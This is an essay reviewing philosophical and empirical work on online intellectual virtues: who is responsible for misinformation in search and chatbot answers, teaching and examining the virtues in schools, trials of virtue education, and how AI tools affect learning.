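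People may learn less from a chatbot's summary than from a web search, even when the summary is correct. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In one, people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used ChatGPT felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original. The difference persisted when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, which suggests that finding and combining the material is part of how people learn it.

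The experiments measured how deep people's knowledge was, not whether it was true. Someone who just wants the date of an event needs only shallow knowledge. The results matter more to a thorough user, who can have good reason both to believe a chatbot's summary and to read further.

### Who owes what

Heersmink holds that people who post information owe others the truth, and that users owe it to themselves to search virtuously, because much online information is false. He limits the users' duty to what is practicable, a condition he takes from Boaz Miller and Isaac Record.

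Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, hold that a belief is justified to the extent that the person formed it responsibly. Someone who phones the office to ask whether a letter has arrived expects her colleague to check the incoming mail, but won't blame him for missing the letter if it has slipped behind a desk. New technology can raise the standard. Once photo-finish cameras were available, judges could no longer responsibly decide close races by eye.

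A user cannot inspect what a search engine has secretly filtered out. Miller and Record hold that even if she does everything practicable, her belief may still be unjustified, and sometimes she should suspend judgement. More often she can consult another source, and because this is easy, it is usually part of her duty. By the same reasoning, users have a greater duty to check a chatbot's answer when it links to its sources, at least when the answer matters.

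Judith Simon, another philosopher, suggests that responsibility may belong to the whole system, because a page of results depends on the user's query and history, the engineers who designed the algorithm, and the site owners who try to raise their ranking. Heersmink objects that it is hard to hold a system to account. He sees this mix of influences as another reason for users to develop their virtues, but he thinks Google is responsible too. He suggests that it could state next to the results whether personalisation, PageRank or both had determined their order, and that it could draw a map of the links between pages.

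Heersmink and colleagues ask more of chatbot developers. They want developers to disclose more about their training data, avoid designs that make a program seem like a person, and have chatbots cite sources and give confidence scores with their answers. Those scores would help only if they were accurate. Heersmink and colleagues concede that reminders of a chatbot's limits will interrupt the conversation, which is part of what makes chatbots useful, and they ask developers to find a balance. They also say twice that the burden should not fall on users alone, a point made less firmly in the 2017 paper.

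Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, would take most of the burden off users. He argues that most people could not reasonably adopt any method that would largely protect them from misinformation on social media. Reflection helps only when a false claim contradicts something a person already knows, and most people know little about vaccine science or election security. He also argues that falsehoods harm even people who disbelieve them. In his view, training would bring gains too small to justify the resources it would take, and reformers should change the platforms instead.

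Millar's argument applies only partly to search. Searching lets people go beyond what they already know, although Aslett and colleagues found that it can backfire when the results are poor. Millar also sets a high standard. A method that does not largely protect people may still be worth teaching if it requires few resources and helps them in many situations, and Heersmink promises improvement rather than protection. *It's not just the web, it's the spider as well* reverses Millar's priorities by putting education before structural change, and notes that people, as well as technology, spread misleading content.

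Schwengerer defends the virtues but agrees that they have limits. In *Intellectual Virtues Online* (2025), a Cardiff University blog post, he admits that virtuous users can partly compensate for a biased algorithm but can't change it, and that they don't control moderation policies or the training data of language models. He also worries that companies could use talk of virtue to shift blame, as the car industry did when cars began killing pedestrians in large numbers in early twentieth-century America. The industry campaigned to make careless walkers responsible, and "jaywalking" became an offence.

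He proposes sorting the problems by who can best solve them. A student can catch an invented reference, for example, by looking it up in a library catalogue, and she should do so before citing it. But every other student who gets the same reference has to repeat the check, while a developer who stops the chatbot from inventing references saves them all from checking. The case for regulation is stronger where a developer has little commercial reason to fix a problem. Smart and Clowes make a similar point about Google, whose parent company had an estimated research budget of $16.2 billion in 2018 and could afford to work on reliability.

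## Teaching the virtues and testing for them

Heersmink wants primary schools, secondary schools and universities to teach the online intellectual virtues. The philosopher Heather Battaly suggested teaching intellectual virtues in undergraduate logic or critical thinking courses. Heersmink thinks the online virtues could be taught there too, but he would prefer separate courses.

He also takes his method from Battaly, who recommends that teachers explain what a virtue is, show students people who have it, and then let them practise identifying virtuous actions, emotions and motives. Heersmink offers his own paper, with its dinosaur search, as an example for teachers to use. Battaly's last step seems too weak as he quotes it, because a pupil can learn to spot a careless search and still search carelessly herself. In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) also want students to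 apply the virtues in class, ideally starting in primary school, because virtues are partly habits and habits take time to form.

### The case for teaching them in school

Heersmink cites figures that Jan van Dijk and Alexander van Deursen published in 2014. Only 28% of Europeans learned any of their Internet skills in formal education, while 57% taught themselves, mainly by trial and error. He considers teaching oneself this way much less efficient than formal study. Heersmink and Knight add that someone who finds a poor way of doing a task online may keep using it. The figures are old and cover Internet skills in general. They suggest that schools were leaving a gap, but they aren't evidence that lessons in virtue would fill it.

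Heersmink's other argument is about fairness. Many jobs, in journalism and finance for example, require people to find things out online, so those who do it well have an advantage. He concludes that everyone should have the same skills, or at least an equal chance to develop them. Teaching everyone would make the competition for jobs fairer, but it wouldn't give everyone a better job, because the advantage shrinks as others catch up. The stronger reason for teaching the whole population is that these skills also help people find out the truth about things like vaccines, and a parent who can do that loses nothing when her neighbours get better at it too.

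A reviewer of Heersmink's paper pointed out that the Internet changes quickly, so the virtues that matter today may matter less in ten or twenty years. Heersmink replies that people have to keep learning throughout their lives, and that independent, critical thinkers will be better prepared to do so. His reply works for the traits themselves, but less well for the knowledge of tools that turns them into online virtues. Teachers would have to keep rewriting that part of the course.

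### Exams with Internet access

Heersmink wants schools to test these skills as well as teach them. His model is Denmark, which tried out exams with Internet access and then adopted them more widely. Students could use most websites, but not those that let them communicate with each other, and software checked their work for plagiarism. Lise Petersen, who coordinated e-learning at the University of Southern Denmark, said the skill was to tell relevant from irrelevant information and put it in context.

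Heersmink and Knight describe the exams as they stood in 2018. The exams had developed from earlier ones in which students received material on CD-ROM. In Danish language exams, students might have to combine political speeches, documentaries and film clips. In mathematics they could look up formulas and check their results on calculation websites, but they had to know which formula to look for.

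The two researchers defend such exams by appealing to the extended mind. If a tool can be part of a person's mind, an exam that takes it away tests only part of what she can do. They distinguish three ways of treating a tool in an exam:

- as a crutch, which the student uses for now but may later do without
- as a lasting part of the skill, as a search engine is for someone researching a news story
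- as something to remove on purpose, to see how the student copes

They compare removing the tool to knocking down a bridge and watching how people try to cross.

But the Danish exams can be justified without appealing to the extended mind, because people will have the Internet at work and at home, and schools want to know how well they use it. Heersmink would still keep traditional written and oral exams without Internet access, because students also need to know facts. Heersmink and Knight add that what people should be able to do unaided, such as mental arithmetic, depends partly on what a society values.

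Research on pocket calculators gives the proposal some support. In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that pupils who practised with calculators but took tests without them gained little, though they lost nothing. Pupils who had calculators in both settings improved consistently. Some of that improvement presumably came from having a calculator during the test, which weakens the argument for matching exams to lessons.

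The Danish rules of 2018 did not have to deal with chatbots. Blocking communication sites stops a student from asking a friend for the answer, but if the rest of the Web stays open, she can ask a chatbot, which may write the whole answer for her. An examiner then has to block chatbots too, or look at how the student reached her answer.

### Marking a search record

Voinea and colleagues propose something similar for essays that students write with a language model. Students keep a "thinking log" that explains how the model influenced their choice of angle. They also check at least one claim and record how they did it. The teacher marks how they used, changed or rejected the model's suggestions. An examiner could mark a web search in much the same way.

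In an invented example, students taking a history exam have forty minutes and Internet access to work out whether the Great Fire of London ended the plague. They hand in a list of their searches with brief reasons. One student's record earns seven marks out of ten.

| What the record shows | Marks | The examiner's reason |
|---|---|---|
| She searches for "how the Great Fire ended the plague", notes that this assumes the answer, and changes it to "did the Great Fire end the plague" | 2 out of 2 | She noticed the slant and removed it |
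| She opens three pages that say yes, and notes that two of them copied the third | 3 out of 3 | She counted them as one source |
| She finds a museum page saying that plague deaths had already fallen before the fire, and prefers it | 2 out of 3 | She compared the evidence but did not check who wrote the other page |
| She stops searching after fifteen minutes | 0 out of 2 | She gave no reason for stopping |

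A student who guessed the right answer would earn few of these marks, and one who searched well but drew the wrong conclusion would earn most of them. But the record doesn't show why a student searched as she did. On Baehr's account, a student who is thorough only for the grade does not have the virtue of thoroughness. A well-coached student might even type a slanted query on purpose to get credit for correcting it.

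The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, uses the example of a lawyer to distinguish skill from virtue. She believes the defendant is innocent but builds a strong case for the prosecution, because she doesn't care what the truth is. She reasons very well and would get full marks in an exam, but she doesn't show intellectual virtue.

This seriously limits what Heersmink's exams can measure, but they are still useful. Competence is one part of a virtue, and a student who can search well is better off than one who can't, whatever her motives. She can also want both a good grade and the truth, and Baehr's later account requires only that people care about truth partly for its own sake. But an examiner should not certify a student's character on the basis of a search record.

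Heersmink and Knight note that schools can also use tests to find out how good their teaching is. A school could compare ungraded searches that pupils made before and after a course, ideally while working on another subject. The pupils would have less reason to try to impress, so their searches would better reflect their habits.

### Virtues or techniques

Adam Carter, Ben Kotzee and Harvey Siegel object that virtue gives less guidance for action than critical thinking does. Telling a pupil to be careful leaves her to work out what to do. She can follow a more specific instruction straight away, such as to leave an unfamiliar page and look up its publisher on other sites, a technique known as lateral reading. The idea of virtue as a mean between two vices also leaves her to work out what to do.

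Heersmink can accept much of this, since his paper recommends techniques too, such as trying different search terms. He can also reply that people who learn a technique may not know when to use it, or may not be motivated to. A pupil who investigates the publisher of every bus timetable is wasting her time. Another may know how to check a page but not bother when the teacher isn't there.

The reply shows that pupils need judgement and motivation as well as techniques, but not that lessons about virtue will give them either. Until there is good evidence that they do, it seems sensible to spend most of the course practising techniques and to use the virtues to explain why the techniques are worth the effort. That would also fit Heersmink's second choice, a place within critical thinking courses, at least as well as his first.

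Smart thinks education for virtue would be valuable but questions whether it is feasible. Finding out whether schools can teach the virtues will take experiments. Smart also argues that we have to understand Internet technologies to judge which virtues people need and whether those virtues will work. Heersmink could accept this, since he wants searchers to learn the limits of their tools.

### What trials have found

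The University of California, Irvine, teaches curiosity, integrity, humility and tenacity through online modules that Pritchard directs. According to UCI Magazine's *In Pursuit of Scholarly Values*, all students learn about these virtues at orientation, and more than 3,000 have chosen to continue with the lessons since 2019. The modules roughly follow Battaly's steps. Students watch videos that explain each virtue and show academics who model good thinking, and they do exercises on where they could use the virtue in their own lives.

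*Inculcating curiosity*, a 2021 pilot study by Gabe Orona and Pritchard, found small gains in curiosity, with effects of 0.18 for enjoyment of demanding thinking and 0.13 for the desire to know things. But the study was not an experiment, so the students might have become more curious anyway, for instance because of their other courses.

Orona, Pritchard and colleagues (2024) followed this with a randomised trial. For extra course credit, 806 undergraduates agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned students within each course to either the virtue modules or additional material on the course's subject. The analysis covered only 424 students, because many dropped out, were ineligible or left questions unanswered. It found only weak evidence that the modules directly increased the virtues. Curiosity and tenacity seemed to respond more than humility and integrity.

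The researchers found clearer evidence of an indirect effect. They were testing the philosopher Lorraine Besser's theory that people acquire a virtue by learning what it is, why it matters and how to use it, and that the "why" comes first. Students who took the modules reported more of this learning, and it was associated with growth in the virtues. However, the researchers asked about this learning only at the end of the trial, so students who had come to think of themselves as more curious may also have been more inclined to say they had learned a lot about curiosity.

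An earlier study by Orona, Pritchard and Arum (2022) also found a positive effect on the virtues, along with large effects on how much students said they knew about them. Together, these results suggest that it is easier to teach people about intellectual virtues than to make them more virtuous. Character education in general has had modest effects, averaging 0.24 standard deviations across various kinds of programme and outcome in a review that Orona and colleagues cite. They note that few studies have looked at effects on character itself.

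None of this tests Heersmink's proposal directly. The trial dealt with general virtues and measured them with surveys, so it can't show whether students became better at judging a search result. The extra credit also raises the problem of motive again, as does the "virtuous learner" certificate that Irvine planned to award from 2025 to graduating students who complete the full curriculum. In a more useful experiment, some classes would have lessons on the virtues and others would have the same number of lessons on lateral reading. Some months later, the researchers would watch both groups look something up without telling the students what was being measured.

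### Learning to think with chatbots

Heersmink's reply to Carr relied on people's skill in finding and judging information. A chatbot can now do much of the finding and judging for them. In *Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills* (2024), Heersmink warns that people's own writing and thinking could become poorer because these systems produce sophisticated text and code from very little input. He wants people to find out what the effects are and decide whether they want them.

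Teachers had similar fears about calculators in the 1970s. Voinea and colleagues report that decades of research found no general loss of mathematical skill, and that pupils gained most when teachers built lessons around the calculator. But they think language models differ from calculators in three ways that matter for learning.

A calculator does only the arithmetic in a task. Friends splitting a bill still have to decide which numbers to add, what to divide by and what the result means. A language model can frame the problem, work it out and interpret the answer, so a student can hand over all of her reasoning. Its answers also look more finished than a bare number. They are harder to check too, because a language model can give a fluent but wrong answer to a good question, whereas a calculator gives the right result if the user enters the right sum.

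Voinea and colleagues recommend four virtues in response. Patience helps a student tolerate uncertainty for a while, and reflective engagement leads her to question and revise what the model gives her. Vigilance makes her look for evidence behind confident prose. Humility, combined with a critical eye, lets her treat the model as a fallible partner whose suggestions she can accept or reject. These virtues closely resemble some on Heersmink's list, such as tenacity, thoroughness and carefulness. The resemblance supports his view that people can apply the same general virtues to new tools once they know how the tools work.

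The software can help too. Voinea and colleagues suggest a study mode that offers hints instead of full answers, or prompts that ask students how confident they are in what they have just read. An experiment described in *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences matter. One group of high school students practised mathematics with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them, and another with an AI tutor that probed their understanding without giving answers. The first group did better than students without AI during practice but worse on a later test taken without AI, by 17% according to Microsoft's 2025 review of research on AI in the classroom. The students who had used the tutor did no worse than those who had never had AI.

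People may also lose skills they already have. Cash and colleagues report a study of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the doctors got an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months they had the tool for some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of those they examined without it. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the drop. The drop was also quick, so the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able to recognise an adenoma. If so, the tool had weakened something closer to a virtue than a skill. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's dispositions towards thinking as an open question.

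They expect basic abilities such as working memory to decline less than learned skills, since training hardly changes those abilities either. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* defends AI more strongly. It cites Andy Clark's argument that humans have always handed mental work over to tools, and says that relying on Google Maps to get around isn't inherently harmful.

This is a good answer for skills that people can do without. Pritchard also sees nothing wrong with letting an ability fade once it is no longer useful, though he thinks a good thinker would keep her virtues regardless. But the ability to judge an answer stays useful as long as the tools make mistakes, and a person who has lost it may not be able to tell when she needs it. Students in Microsoft's review who relied on AI often overestimated how much they had learned, and in the mathematics experiment the weakest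 students suffered most.

The review also found that poorer American college students tended to know less about the limits of chatbots and to trust them too much, so Heersmink's fairness argument applies to chatbots as well as search engines. Microsoft advises teachers not to introduce AI until students have mastered the basics of a subject. Teachers can follow this advice and still start teaching the virtues in primary school, because a child can learn to ask how someone knows something long before she uses a chatbot.
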